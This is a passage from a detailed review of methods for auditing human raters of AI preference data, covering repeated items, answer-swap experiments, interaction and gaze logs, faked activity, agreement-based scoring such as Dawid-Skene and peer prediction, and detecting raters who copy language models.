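An auditor can repeat clear pairs as well as close ones to separate carelessness from unsettled opinions. A rater who reverses a choice when one answer is plainly wrong probably wasn't reading at least one of those times. Reversals only on close pairs are harder to interpret, because the rater may be careful but undecided, or may read only when the choice looks easy. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option, which would let careful raters report that they have no preference.

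They also suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Fifteen to 20 repeats are enough to catch someone who chooses at random on every item, but too few to catch someone who skips a fifth of them.

### Swapping the chosen answer

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then showed them the rejected face as if it were the one they had chosen. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

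In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried this with AI answers. Fifty raters on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's public preference data. After some of the choices, Wu showed raters a single answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice in writing. On four of the 20 items, this was the answer they had rejected. The answer had no "A" or "B" label, and raters could not see it next to the other one.

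That gave 200 swaps. Language models compared each justification with the two answers, and Wu reports a manual check of their initial classifications.

| What the rater wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

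Raters failed to object to 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. Wu's margin of error runs from 86% to 94%, but the real uncertainty is larger because each rater contributed four swaps.

Some raters did notice these swaps, which Wu describes as undetected. The analysis counted a swap as detected only if the rater mentioned it in the justification. In a questionnaire after the task, nine people who had never objected described the swap. In all, 40% of the raters showed some awareness of it. Some may have carried on because they assumed the website had made a mistake.

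### Written rationales as proof of reading

In Wu's experiment, people wrote convincing justifications for answers they had rejected, so a written rationale doesn't prove that a rater checked the outputs, even if it seems like better evidence than a click. When raters didn't object to a swap, their justifications were similar in length and timing to those for their real choices. A reviewer who looks only for short or hurried rationales would therefore miss these cases.

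One item asked why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The rater chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate". Someone who had chosen at random could have written the same comment just by reading the answer shown after the choice.

The 71 vague justifications are even weaker evidence. "Good response. I like it" would fit almost any item. Wu's software required a minimum length and some variety of words, but it still accepted text without any information about either answer.

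The 69 justifications that described the original choice are better evidence that raters read the answers. For example, one rater praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared in the chosen answer but not in the one on the screen. The rater must have remembered it from the previous page. Some of the other matches may be coincidences, because two answers to the same question often contain similar details.

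A rationale is therefore more convincing if the rater writes it after both answers have disappeared. The auditor could ask for a specific fault in the rejected answer, which would require the rater to remember something about both. The test would still favour raters with good memories, and a rater could keep a copy of the text.

Even an honest and detailed rationale can't rule out a shortcut label. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. A rater could similarly choose the answer on the right because of its position and sincerely believe they chose it for its accuracy.

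### What a missed swap says about the first choice

Wu takes the missed swaps as evidence that preference labels don't reflect stable preferences. But the swap happened after the rater had chosen, so it tested whether the rater remembered the answer, reread the new page and was willing to object. A careful rater might trust the heading and start writing from memory, which would explain many of the 69 justifications that described the original choice.

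People also miss swaps on subjects that matter to them. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, researchers reversed people's answers to moral questions, and people noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time. Missing a swap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone answered carelessly. A swap between two similar chatbot answers is probably even easier to miss, since a rater may have had only a slight preference and little reason to remember it.

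Some of the first choices in Wu's experiment may still have been careless. The raters agreed with the dataset's original labels 56% of the time, below the 63% that Anthropic's researchers reported. The gap could also come from the choice of pairs or from differences in taste. Wu's quality checks screened for bots and unusual response patterns, so they can't show whether people read the answers. A better experiment would include gold items and test whether the raters who got them right also noticed more swaps. It would also compare how often raters notice swaps on close pairs and on pairs where one answer is plainly wrong.

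Missed swaps show that raters can't be relied on to catch a software fault that mixes up the answers, and that asking them to confirm their earlier choices would be a poor check. Missed swaps don't put errors into ordinary preference data, because the software records the label before anyone asks for a justification.

Swaps are also a risky way to audit people who are still producing labels. Wu cites studies in which people carried a switched preference into later choices, and others in which altered answers to a political survey shifted how people intended to vote. Swapping answers during paid work could similarly influence raters' later judgements. Unlike repeating items, it also requires deceiving the raters.

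## Watching the work: time and interaction logs

Telemetry, a log of how the rater worked, adds nothing to the rater's work, unlike planted items, repeats and swaps. It covers every label instead of a sample. An auditor can also use it on questions of taste, because it doesn't require a correct answer.

### From browser events to features

A script on the task page can record and timestamp every click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and change of window. *Instrumenting the Crowd* (Rzeszotarski and Kittur, 2011) describes an early system of this kind, built for Mechanical Turk. The software merged each run of scrolling or mouse movement into a single event with a total distance. It also marked pauses, because someone who stops scrolling may be reading.

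In one example, two workers write tags for a picture. The first types a tag, jumps to the next field and immediately types another. The second pauses, types a tag, scrolls back to the picture and pauses again before going on. An employer who saw only the tags might not notice the difference.

To compare many workers, an analyst summarises each log as a set of features, such as total time, time with the page in focus, distance scrolled and number of clicks. Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, also counted short sequences of events, such as a click followed by a scroll. Researchers then train a statistical model on work of known quality to find which features go with good work.

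Logs of preference labeling contain much less than logs of tagging tasks. The rater may scroll a little and click on A or B, so the auditor has to rely mostly on time. Typing and pasting matter only if the rater also writes something, such as a critique, in which case they can suggest that the rater used a language model.

### Minimum reading times

The simplest test compares the time a rater took with the time it takes to read the text. Two 300-word outputs take 144 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A rater who decided after 12 seconds would have had to read 3,000 words a minute to finish both, so they almost certainly didn't read both in full.

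A label made in 12 seconds may still be careful, since that is enough time to spot an obvious flaw in the first line. Many people also skim. A rater who reads every second sentence needs about 72 seconds and may still find the important differences. The professional reader who compared pairs of 500-word stories in a median of 108 seconds would have needed to read over 550 words a minute to read every word. A company that required 250 words a minute or slower would have rejected most of that reader's work.

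An obvious flaw can justify a quick decision, so an auditor can count quick decisions over many items. Suppose trusted raters decide 5% of comparisons within 12 seconds. A rater with the same habits would make ten or more such decisions in 100 comparisons only about 3% of the time. A rater who clicks through a fifth of the items in a few seconds each would almost always reach ten. This test needs only 100 ordinary labels, whereas an expert would have to inspect 1,615 to catch the same rater on close comparisons. The test stops working once the rater learns to wait before clicking.

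Long times are even harder to interpret than short ones, because a rater can open a task and leave it. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur compared their logs with Mechanical Turk's own timer, the two differed by an average of 21 seconds for a task that took 73 seconds, and by 27 and 37 seconds for two longer tasks. Much of the difference in the short task came from a few submissions where workers had accepted the task and then left it open. A company that relies on the platform's timer would count the time those workers spent elsewhere as reading time.

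Counting only the time when the page is in focus solves part of this problem. The rater could still leave the page in front and look at a phone. Some software stops the clock after a period without mouse or keyboard activity, but raters can also go a long time without either while reading. If a 300-word output fits on the screen, a careful rater might not touch the mouse for 72 seconds. A clock that stops after 30 seconds would remove more than half of that reading time.

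An auditor can estimate how long each task should take instead of choosing a time limit by hand. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2016) developed a method that estimates each task's true duration together with the workers' reliability and the correct answers. On two public datasets in which workers matched names in a text to database entries, its answers were up to 11% more accurate than those of earlier methods. It would need changes for preference labels, which often have no correct answer. A simpler option is to time trusted raters on each of the same pairs.

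Comparing each rater's times across items of different lengths avoids setting a single cutoff for everyone. At 250 words a minute, a 600-word pair of answers takes 96 seconds longer to read than a 200-word pair. The difference should be smaller for faster readers, but still present. A rater who takes the same time on long and short pairs probably isn't reading to the end. They may be judging from the opening lines, choosing the longer answer or clicking at random, and the times alone don't show which.

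### Quick answers and clear preferences

Even a rater who reads everything will decide faster on some pairs than on others. Psychologists often explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person collects noisy evidence for each option until one side is far enough ahead. The evidence builds up quickly when one option is clearly better but wavers when the options are close, so close decisions take longer.

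In its simplest form, this model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula. If m is the difference between the two answers' scores and p is the probability of choosing the better one, the average deliberation time, as a share of the time needed for a toss-up, is

relative time = 2(2p − 1) / m

If raters choose the better answer in a pair 60% of the time, the score difference is about 0.4, and in the model they deliberate 99% as long as they would over a toss-up. If they choose it 90% of the time, the difference is 2.2 and they deliberate 73% as long. For a gold item where they choose it 99.99% of the time, they deliberate 22% as long. These figures exclude the time raters need to read the answers. The model also comes from simple decisions that usually take seconds, so it may fit comparisons of two long texts less well.

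The reading data from de Langis and colleagues also suggest that carelessness isn't the main reason raters disagree. Their interface blurred all the text, and raters moved the mouse over words to reveal them. Raters who agreed with each other spent 315 milliseconds per word on the answers, while raters who disagreed spent 338. If carelessness were the main reason, the disagreeing raters should have been faster. The result makes more sense if raters read more slowly and disagree more often when two answers are close in quality.

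The difference of 23 milliseconds per word is far too small to judge a single label by, since it adds up to only about six seconds over the two answers, which averaged 272 words in total. De Langis and colleagues still suggest flagging labels as possibly low-quality when the rater read abnormally fast. This fits their result, since moderately fast raters may have clear preferences while extremely fast ones haven't read the answers. But the result also means that an auditor shouldn't treat every extra second as a sign of care.

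Reading order is also ambiguous. In 54% of comparisons, raters returned to a section they had already left, most often the answer they went on to choose. Raters who agreed were more likely to return to a section, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. A rater who goes back and forth is clearly working, but may be unable to decide. A company that trusted only quick and direct decisions would lose some of its most careful labels on close pairs.

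An auditor can distinguish raters who read quickly from those who click without reading by comparing their times on clear pairs, where one output is obviously better, and close pairs. A rater who reads the outputs and has clear preferences should take longer on the close pairs. Someone who clicks without reading can't tell which pairs are close, so their times should be about the same on both.

### Predicting quality from a log

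Rzeszotarski and Kittur tested whether they could use logs to predict the quality of work on three tasks. In the first, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words, and the researchers counted 80% correct as a pass. In the second, workers wrote tags for four pictures, and two judges decided which submissions were clear cheating. The third gave workers a passage about Marie Curie or the first voyage around the world, followed by nine questions.

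| Task | Submissions | What the model predicted | Result | Result without a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nouns | 185 | Pass or fail | 83.2% correct | 63% (always "pass") |
| Tagging pictures | 114 | Cheating or not | 93.0% correct | 85% (always "not cheating") |
| Reading comprehension | 63 | Number of correct answers | Correlation of 0.26 | None |

The noun result is weaker than it looks because the log partly revealed the workers' answers. Only about 11 of the 40 words were nouns, and a worker who ticked nothing scored 73%. The number of clicks therefore showed roughly how many nouns the worker had marked. When the researchers removed the features based on clicks and ticked boxes, accuracy fell to 78.3%, still well above 63%.

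The 185 submissions also came from only 21 people, so the training data usually included other work by the people whose submissions were held back for testing. The model may have identified individuals by their habits, and good workers tended to stay good. Adding each worker's identity as an input raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.33 to 0.89. This suggests that, for a company that already knows its raters, past accuracy is much more informative than a log.

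In the tagging task, the best predictors of cheating were total time and the number of different characters a worker typed. The second measure reflects what the worker submitted as much as how they worked, since someone who writes few tags types few different characters.

Reading comprehension is the task most like comparing AI outputs, and it had the weakest correlation, at 0.26, which means the log explained about 7% of the variation in scores. Skill probably accounts for much of the rest, because people can read a passage carefully and still misunderstand it. The researchers included one question that workers could answer without reading the passage, and the answer was wrong in only four of the 63 submissions. Few people were clicking at random, so the model had little obvious carelessness to detect.

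Goyal and colleagues ran a larger test in which 106 workers completed 3,984 tasks, judging whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. Their models predicted whether each judgement matched an expert's.

| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict a match) | 65.6% |
| Counts and times from the log | 67.4% |
| Order of events in the log | 68.4% |
| The worker's past answers, without a log | 69.6% |
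| Past answers and order of events | 70.3% |

The best model that used only the log made 28 more correct predictions per 1,000 judgements than a model that always predicted a match. When a person's past answers were available, adding the log improved accuracy by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. A simpler method, similar to Rzeszotarski and Kittur's, scored 61.5%, which is worse than always predicting a match.

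These comparisons may slightly understate the value of the logs, because a model that always predicts a match never finds a bad label. A log-based model finds some bad labels but raises a few false alarms. It was also 68.8% accurate for workers who were not in its training data, which matters because an auditor may have no other evidence about a new rater.

Weak predictions can also help decide where to collect more labels. In a simulation, Goyal and colleagues added labels to an item only while the logs suggested that its existing labels were low quality. This took 9% fewer labels than using every available label, and the combined answers were about as accurate. A wrong prediction here means collecting one extra label, which is less serious than wrongly accusing a rater, who could lose the job.

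One difficulty is deciding what good work looks like in a log. In 2016, Kazai and Zitouni trained a model on the behaviour of professional judges as well as crowd workers. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this nearly doubled the accuracy of identifying poor workers in some tasks. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at about 50% or lower, so the earlier model must have been weak on those tasks. The method requires experts to do the same work while software logs their behaviour, which makes it expensive to use widely.

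### What a 70% accurate model means for one label

The most favourable results come from a task in which careful work involves visible movement. In *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing based on Fine-Grained Behavioral Features*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2021) had 258 people draw boxes around everyone in a set of photographs. They logged each box separately and predicted whether its overlap with the correct box was above average. The predictions were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 60.8% for always guessing the more common result. Workers who spent longer on a box and moved the mouse slowly as they started and finished it tended to get higher predicted scores.

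For whole photographs, accuracy rose to 83.4%, compared with 66.3% for always guessing the more common result. However, a model using only properties of the photograph, such as its size and visual complexity, reached 75.8% with no data about the worker. An auditor of preference labels should likewise account for the length and difficulty of each pair. Otherwise, the model may flag raters because they were given hard items.

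Interaction logs are probably less useful for detecting careful work when raters compare two answers than when they draw boxes. Drawing a box carefully requires adjusting the mouse, but a rater may sit still while carefully comparing answers.

Even 70% accuracy would be too low for judging individual labels. Suppose 10% of labels are careless, and a model correctly classifies 70% of the careless labels and 70% of the careful ones. In every 100 labels, it would flag seven careless ones and 27 careful ones. A company that deleted every flagged label would lose about a third of its data, and about four fifths of what it deleted would be careful labels.

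Averaging over many labels from the same rater helps only if the model's mistakes are independent, and they often aren't, because the same harmless habit can trigger a false alarm every time. For example, a rater who uses keyboard shortcuts will move the mouse less on every item, however carefully they read. *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks* uses interviews, surveys, and logs of clicks and keystrokes to examine the tools and techniques that experienced workers use to finish tasks efficiently.

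Comparing raters with their own earlier work avoids some of these mistakes. Feldman and Bernstein (2014), in *Behavior-Based Quality Assurance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, adapted a method that factories use to detect drift in a production process. They tested 15 behavioural measures as signs of a drop in quality and reported promising but preliminary results. This method would flag a rater who suddenly became much faster, but not one who had always read quickly. It would also fail to detect someone who was careless from the first day.

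A company can also respond to a log while the rater is still working. *LabelAId* is software that warns people when it infers that they have made a labelling mistake. In an experiment, 34 people marked obstacles and other problems on pavements in street images. The group that received warnings had 19.2% higher precision (the share of marked problems that were real) and did not work more slowly. The software combined data on behaviour with rules about what such problems look like, so the logs explain only part of the improvement. Fewer such rules would exist for preference labels, but a message such as "you haven't opened the second answer" would need only the log.

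### When software fills in the answers

Logs are most useful when they record something a person could not have done. In a second experiment by Pei and colleagues, 427 workers chose the emotion expressed in each line of a dialogue. The researchers called a label suspicious if the worker had spent almost no time on it, had not clicked or pressed a key, and had not selected any of the buttons for that line. In one log, all 14 lines of a dialogue were labeled "neutral" within a tenth of a second.

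With a time limit of 0.1 seconds, 47.8% of the 49,395 labels counted as suspicious. Raising the limit to half a second increased the share only to 54.9%. The exact limit made little difference because most of these labels probably came from browser tools that fill in forms automatically. It matters more when setting a minimum reading time for long AI outputs, because the times of honest and careless raters overlap.

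To check the rule, the researchers inspected 200 suspicious and 200 ordinary labels by hand and agreed with it on 90% of them. They relied largely on the same logs, so this check is only partly independent. Some of the false alarms came from workers who used a tool to fill in a default answer and then corrected the lines where it was wrong. This can be a sensible way to work when most lines are neutral, but it leaves no clicks in the log for the unchanged lines. The rule also passed some workers who chose "anger" for every line of one dialogue and "joy" for every line of another, because they entered these answers by hand.

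Effort also varied within a single task. About 35% of the completed dialogues contained both suspicious and ordinary labels, 30% contained only suspicious ones, and 35% contained only ordinary ones. In one case, a worker spent time correcting the first three lines, then scrolled down and submitted the rest unchanged. The average time for that dialogue could have looked normal, so an auditor needs a separate record for each comparison, even if several appear on one page.

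Asking workers whether they used tools to work faster did little to identify those with suspicious logs. Of the 167 people who answered a later survey, 40 said they used such tools and 127 denied it. The researchers found suspicious behaviour in the logs of seven who reported using them (18%) and 18 who denied it (14%). Some who denied using tools may have been lying, and some who reported using them did so only for harmless purposes such as refreshing a page.

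### Where raters look

Time on the page doesn't show which answer a rater read, but eye tracking can give a better indication. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they evaluated model answers, and found that people read the answers they preferred differently from those they didn't. Eye tracking normally requires special equipment, so a company could not easily use it with raters who work from home.

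In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), Mechanical Turk workers asked chatbots about topics they had chosen, and in 695 cases they compared two models' answers side by side. About ten times a second, software used the worker's own webcam to estimate which character they were looking at and recorded where the mouse was. The researchers then tried to predict which answer the worker preferred.

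| Information the model used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% to 56% |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 62.7% |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% |

People tended to spend more time on the answer they liked and to read further into it. The mouse was a good substitute for gaze on long answers because people had to scroll to read them. On short answers, mouse position was only weakly related to where people were looking.

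The 64.2% accuracy is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features from the whole dataset, including the parts they later used for testing. With all the features, the model was right 60.7% of the time, which is still better than the models that read only the text.

But predicting a rater's choice doesn't show whether the rater made it carefully. A rater who reads only the left answer and then picks it is very predictable but hasn't compared the two. To test diligence, the researchers would need to know which choices were careful. For example, they could include gold items, which have known correct answers, and check whether raters who got them wrong had read differently from those who got them right.

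Chang and colleagues used gaze to look for poor work. Of the 83 participants, 39 fell below a minimum for how much of their gaze was on the answers or how much of the text they had viewed. The researchers also read participants' summaries of their conversations, and in the end removed 24 people. At least 15 people with suspicious gaze data therefore stayed in the study. Bad tracking is a likely reason, since cameras vary and people move their heads. The researchers had accepted a tracking accuracy of 70% during set-up to avoid losing too many participants.

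Some of the remaining participants' gaze patterns suggested that they had barely read the answer, though webcam errors could also explain some of these cases. De Langis and colleagues consider webcams too imprecise to track the small eye movements of reading, so they blurred the text instead.

Blurring gives much firmer evidence, because a rater can't read a word without uncovering it. On average, raters spent at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the answers. This underestimates how much they read, since people pass quickly over words such as "the". In 1.9% of comparisons, they viewed less than a tenth of the words. The researchers dropped these comparisons but suggested that some raters had moved on by accident and couldn't go back in the software.

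The 1.9% figure may not apply to ordinary rating work. These raters had good records on Prolific, did only ten comparisons, and knew that the mouse controlled what they could see. The interface also slows the work, so a company that used it would have to pay for the extra time. In a pilot study, 20 of the 68 people who answered a survey mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, and some of them said it helped them focus. Seven disliked it, mainly because it slowed their reading.

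Time, scrolling and gaze measure a rater's exposure to text, which doesn't establish that the rater evaluated it. A rater can look at every word of both answers while thinking about something else, or read them properly and then pick the one on the left because choosing seems pointless. In Rzeszotarski and Kittur's comprehension test, features such as time, scrolling and mouse movement explained little of what people had understood.

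Lack of exposure is more informative. If one answer never appeared on the rater's screen, the rater can't have compared the two. If the rater saw the beginning of both but never scrolled to the end, they may still have seen enough to make a good choice. An auditor who finds many such labels could check whether the rater also misses flaws found only near the end.

### Faked activity

A rater who knows about a minimum time can open a comparison, do something else and return when enough time has passed. The rater loses nothing by waiting if they can work on another task meanwhile. Logging window changes makes this harder on one computer but doesn't detect the use of a second device. Scrolling and mouse movement are also easy to fake, either by hand or with a script.

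Rzeszotarski and Kittur merged repeated events partly so that someone who scrolls up and down for a minute produces one long scroll in the condensed log, not hundreds of separate actions. A rater faking activity more elaborately would include pauses and movements of varying length. An auditor could compare the logs with those of trusted raters on the same items, but a rater could copy the timing of genuine work.

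To collect examples of clever cheating, the researchers also asked some of the people in the picture-tagging task to do as little as possible without getting caught by an inattentive employer. Many of the submissions were acceptable, so the researchers combined them with the ordinary ones. Some workers may have misunderstood the request, or convincing cheating may have taken as much effort as doing the task.

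This is less likely to protect preference labels. A worker faking tags has to write words that fit the picture, but any choice between A and B looks acceptable. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that workers who choose answers at random by hand could escape detection, and describe this as a common limitation of using behaviour to check quality. Gold items can still catch such a rater, because a convincing log doesn't help the rater find the better answer.

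### Missing logs and privacy

Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked for 390 submissions across their three tasks and had no logs for 28 of them, about 7%. Some browsers did not report events properly, and extensions that block scripts can prevent logging. A company that treats a missing log as evidence of cheating will punish people for their browser settings, but ignoring missing logs gives careless raters an easy way to avoid the check. It would be fairer to ask raters with missing logs to use a supported browser, or to give them more gold items.

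Logging can also collect much more than an auditor needs. A script that records every key press could capture a password or private message typed into the wrong field, with no visible sign to the person typing. Rzeszotarski and Kittur therefore had workers press a button to send their logs. De Langis and colleagues warn that mouse-movement records could identify people, and they removed identifying information before their analysis. Chang and colleagues stored no webcam video, but they worry that research like theirs could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

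Paid raters may have little choice about consenting to monitoring if refusing means losing the work, and some already face time limits and commercial monitoring software. Pei and colleagues told workers that the researchers would examine how people completed the tasks, and they argue that this openness can deter careless work. Dishonest raters also learn from it that they need to fake their activity, though a company can disclose what it records without publishing the exact cutoffs it uses.

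For most checks on preference labels, a company could store how long each answer was visible, how far the rater scrolled, how long the page was in focus and when the rater chose. It doesn't need raw key presses or video, and it could delete the stored data once the audit and any appeal are over.

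## Comparing raters with one another and with language models

A rater who doesn't read the AI outputs can fake a log of careful reading, but will find it harder to match the choices of raters who did read them. Careful raters respond to the same two texts, so their choices should tend to agree, while someone who clicks at random should match other raters only by chance. An auditor can measure this agreement without knowing which output is better, but only if the raters labelled some of the same items. A company that gives each comparison to one person would therefore have to pay for some comparisons several times.

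### Estimating answers and accuracy together

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the classic method for estimating raters' accuracy when the correct answers are unknown. It starts with a rough guess at the answers and counts each rater's mistakes against that guess. It then weights the raters' votes by their estimated accuracy to work out the most likely answers, and repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) outlines these steps and compares its own method with Dawid and Skene's.

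Suppose four raters label six pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that A and B are equally common and that each rater has a single accuracy.

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Share of votes for A | Probability of A after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | A | A | B | A | 75% | 82% |
| 3 | B | B | B | A | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | B | B | B | B | 0% | 5% |
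| 5 | A | B | A | B | 50% | 67% |
| 6 | B | B | B | A | 25% | 5% |

The first guess at the probability that an answer is right is the share of votes it received. A rater's estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities across their answers. Rater 1's answers have probabilities of 75%, 75%, 75%, 100%, 50% and 75%, which average 75%. The estimated accuracy is also 75% for Rater 2, 67% for Rater 3 and 50% for Rater 4.

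The next step turns these accuracies into weights. A rater who is right 75% of the time is three times as likely to be right as wrong, so their vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by 3. Rater 3's vote multiplies the odds by 2, and Rater 4's by 1, which leaves them unchanged. On pair 5, Raters 1 and 3 chose A and Raters 2 and 4 chose B, so the odds of A are (3 × 2) / (3 × 1), or 2 to 1. The method therefore gives A a probability of 67%, even though the votes were tied.

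With the new probabilities, the four accuracies become 88%, 82%, 77% and 38%. If the auditor keeps iterating, they settle at 100%, 83%, 83% and 33%. The method now treats Rater 1's answers as the truth, which is a reason to be cautious about using it on so few items. Rater 4 matches those answers on two of the six pairs, and a rater who flipped coins would match two or fewer about a third of the time.

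For each rater, the full method estimates the chance of answering A when A is right and the chance of answering A when B is right. Both are 100% for a rater who always picks A, so that rater's votes don't affect the method's estimate of which answer is right. An auditor who combines the two chances into one accuracy figure can miss this, because a rater who always picks A is 80% accurate if A is right on 80% of items.

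"Accuracy" is also a misleading name for preference labels. When there is no correct answer, the method can only estimate how closely a rater follows the pattern that best explains all the raters' choices.

### Rewarding agreement beyond what habit explains

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a simple version of peer prediction for tasks with two possible answers. It pairs a rater with a peer who labelled the same item and calculates

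score = agreement on this item − agreement expected from their other answers

The first term is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. For the second, let a be the share of other items on which the rater answers A, and b the peer's share, counted on different items. Two people who answered at random with these frequencies would agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If both raters always answer A, they agree every time, but a and b are both 1, so the expected agreement is also 1 and the score is 0. If only the first rater always answers A, they agree whenever the peer answers A, which happens with probability b. The expected agreement is also b, so the average score is again 0. The average score is also 0 for a rater who answers by flipping a coin, whatever the coin's bias.

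Subtracting the agreement expected by chance matters most when one answer is much more common. Suppose 90% of outputs are acceptable and careful reviewers judge each one correctly 90% of the time. A careful reviewer then agrees with another careful reviewer on 82% of outputs, and so does a reviewer who approves everything. After the subtraction, the careful reviewer's average score is 0.115 and the other's is 0.

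In general, if careful raters are right with probability p, and P_A and P_B are the shares of items where A and B are right, a careful rater's average score is

2(2p − 1)² · P_A · P_B

The published formula omits the factor of 2, which changes the size of the payment but not the argument. With the factor included, the payment is 0.18 when p is 80% and the better answer is equally often on either side. Coin flips earn nothing, so the score is proportional to the commitment rate. A rater who skips a fifth of the items and is compared with careful peers scores 0.8 × 0.18, or 0.144.

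This difference is small, so an auditor who compares each label with one peer's would need about 1,085 shared items to tell these two raters apart at the error rates used for expert checks. Peers' labels are no more informative than those of an equally accurate expert, but the company may already have them.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also want to motivate raters, so they pay them in proportion to their scores. They prove that if everyone else works carefully and reports honestly, nobody can earn more by doing otherwise, provided the payment covers the effort. No other stable combination of strategies pays the raters more. The proof assumes that each item has a right answer, that raters who make an effort are at least as good as chance, and that raters who make none are guessing. In preference labelling, an item may have no right answer, and raters who make no effort may do something other than guess.

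### Careful minorities and shared shortcuts

Suppose all careful raters agree on half of the pairs. On the other half, 70% of the raters always prefer the more detailed answer and 30% always prefer the brief one. The company randomizes which side each answer appears on, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%.

| Rater | Agreement with a random careful peer | Peer prediction score |
|---|---|---|
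| Careful, prefers detail | 85% | 0.35 |
| Careful, prefers brevity | 65% | 0.15 |
| Prefers detail, but flips a coin on 57% of items | 65% | 0.15 |
| Flips a coin on every item | 50% | 0 |

The careful rater who likes brief answers gets the same score as someone who skips more than half of the work. Dawid and Skene's method can give this rater an even lower score. With many raters per pair, it would treat the majority's answers as correct. Raters who prefer brevity match those answers on half of the pairs, so their estimated accuracy is 50%, the same as that of someone who chooses at random.

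An auditor can often find a careful minority with its own taste by comparing every pair of raters instead of giving each rater one score. If the minority prefers brief answers, for example, two of its members might agree on every item, while two coin-flippers would agree on about half. A score well below zero is also a sign that a rater isn't guessing, because random clicking doesn't produce such scores over many items. In this example, the raters who prefer brevity would score −0.2 if the auditor looked only at the disputed pairs of answers. But comparing raters with one another can't clear a careful rater whose taste nobody else shares, and it can't distinguish the careful minority from a group that always picks the shorter answer without reading.

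Shared shortcuts cause the opposite error, giving careless raters high scores. Two raters who always choose the longer answer agree on every item, but their expected agreement is only 50%, because the longer answer is on the left half the time. Subtracting that leaves a score of 0.5, the highest average possible here and almost three times the 0.18 that careful raters earned in the earlier example. The subtraction ensures that raters can't gain by always choosing the same side, but it doesn't catch a rule based on length, because that rule gives different answers to different items, as careful raters do.

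If three out of five raters always choose the longer answer, it wins every majority vote. Dawid and Skene's method then estimates that those three raters are perfectly accurate. The estimated accuracy of the two careful raters is the share of pairs on which they preferred the longer answer. If that share were 57%, as estimated for Chatbot Arena, the careful raters would look only slightly better than chance.

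When the company knows the shortcut, it can correct for it by grouping the pairs by whether the longer answer is on the left or right, then calculating scores within each group. A rater who chooses by length alone gives the same answer throughout each group and earns nothing.

### Raters who ask a language model

Raters who share the shortcut of copying a language model are harder to detect than raters who judge by length, because the model's choices often match those of careful people. In one collection of preference data, Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels were initially more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. A rater who copied GPT-4 could therefore have looked more careful than an expert.

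A rater who lets a language model choose the answers will usually pass gold items. If the company used a reward model to pick these items, that model was already very certain of each answer, and a different model will probably choose the same answer.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether a language model could blend into a group of human raters. They replaced each person in turn with a model, kept everyone else's labels, and recalculated how well the group agreed. With film ratings, the change in agreement was small enough to pass their equivalence test (p = 0.004). With statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, they could not establish equivalence (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result doesn't show that an auditor could pick out the model, since noisy data can also keep a test from establishing equivalence. The film result covers only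 overall agreement, so a more specific comparison might still have found the model.

### How many raters use models

In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarise research abstracts. This was the first widely cited estimate of language model use by such workers, but their task was writing rather than choosing between answers.

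*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on Prolific a few weeks after the first. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4 and on summaries that people had written before such models were available. They used it to estimate model use among 161 workers at 33% to 35%. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries when workers had pasted text and 9% when they hadn't. It had no information about pasting, so this difference is good evidence that it was detecting something real.

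The researchers then tried to prevent model use among 720 workers. They asked some directly not to use a language model and asked others, more vaguely, to use their own words. They also made copying harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Without any of these measures, estimated use was 27.6%. A direct request combined with an image reduced it to 15.9%. The vaguer request had no clear effect.

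Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was a poor substitute for detection. Strict rules that rarely raise false alarms identified 31 workers as model users, and only 11 of them admitted it. Veselovsky and colleagues also note that a researcher who disables pasting to prevent model use can no longer use pasting as evidence of it.

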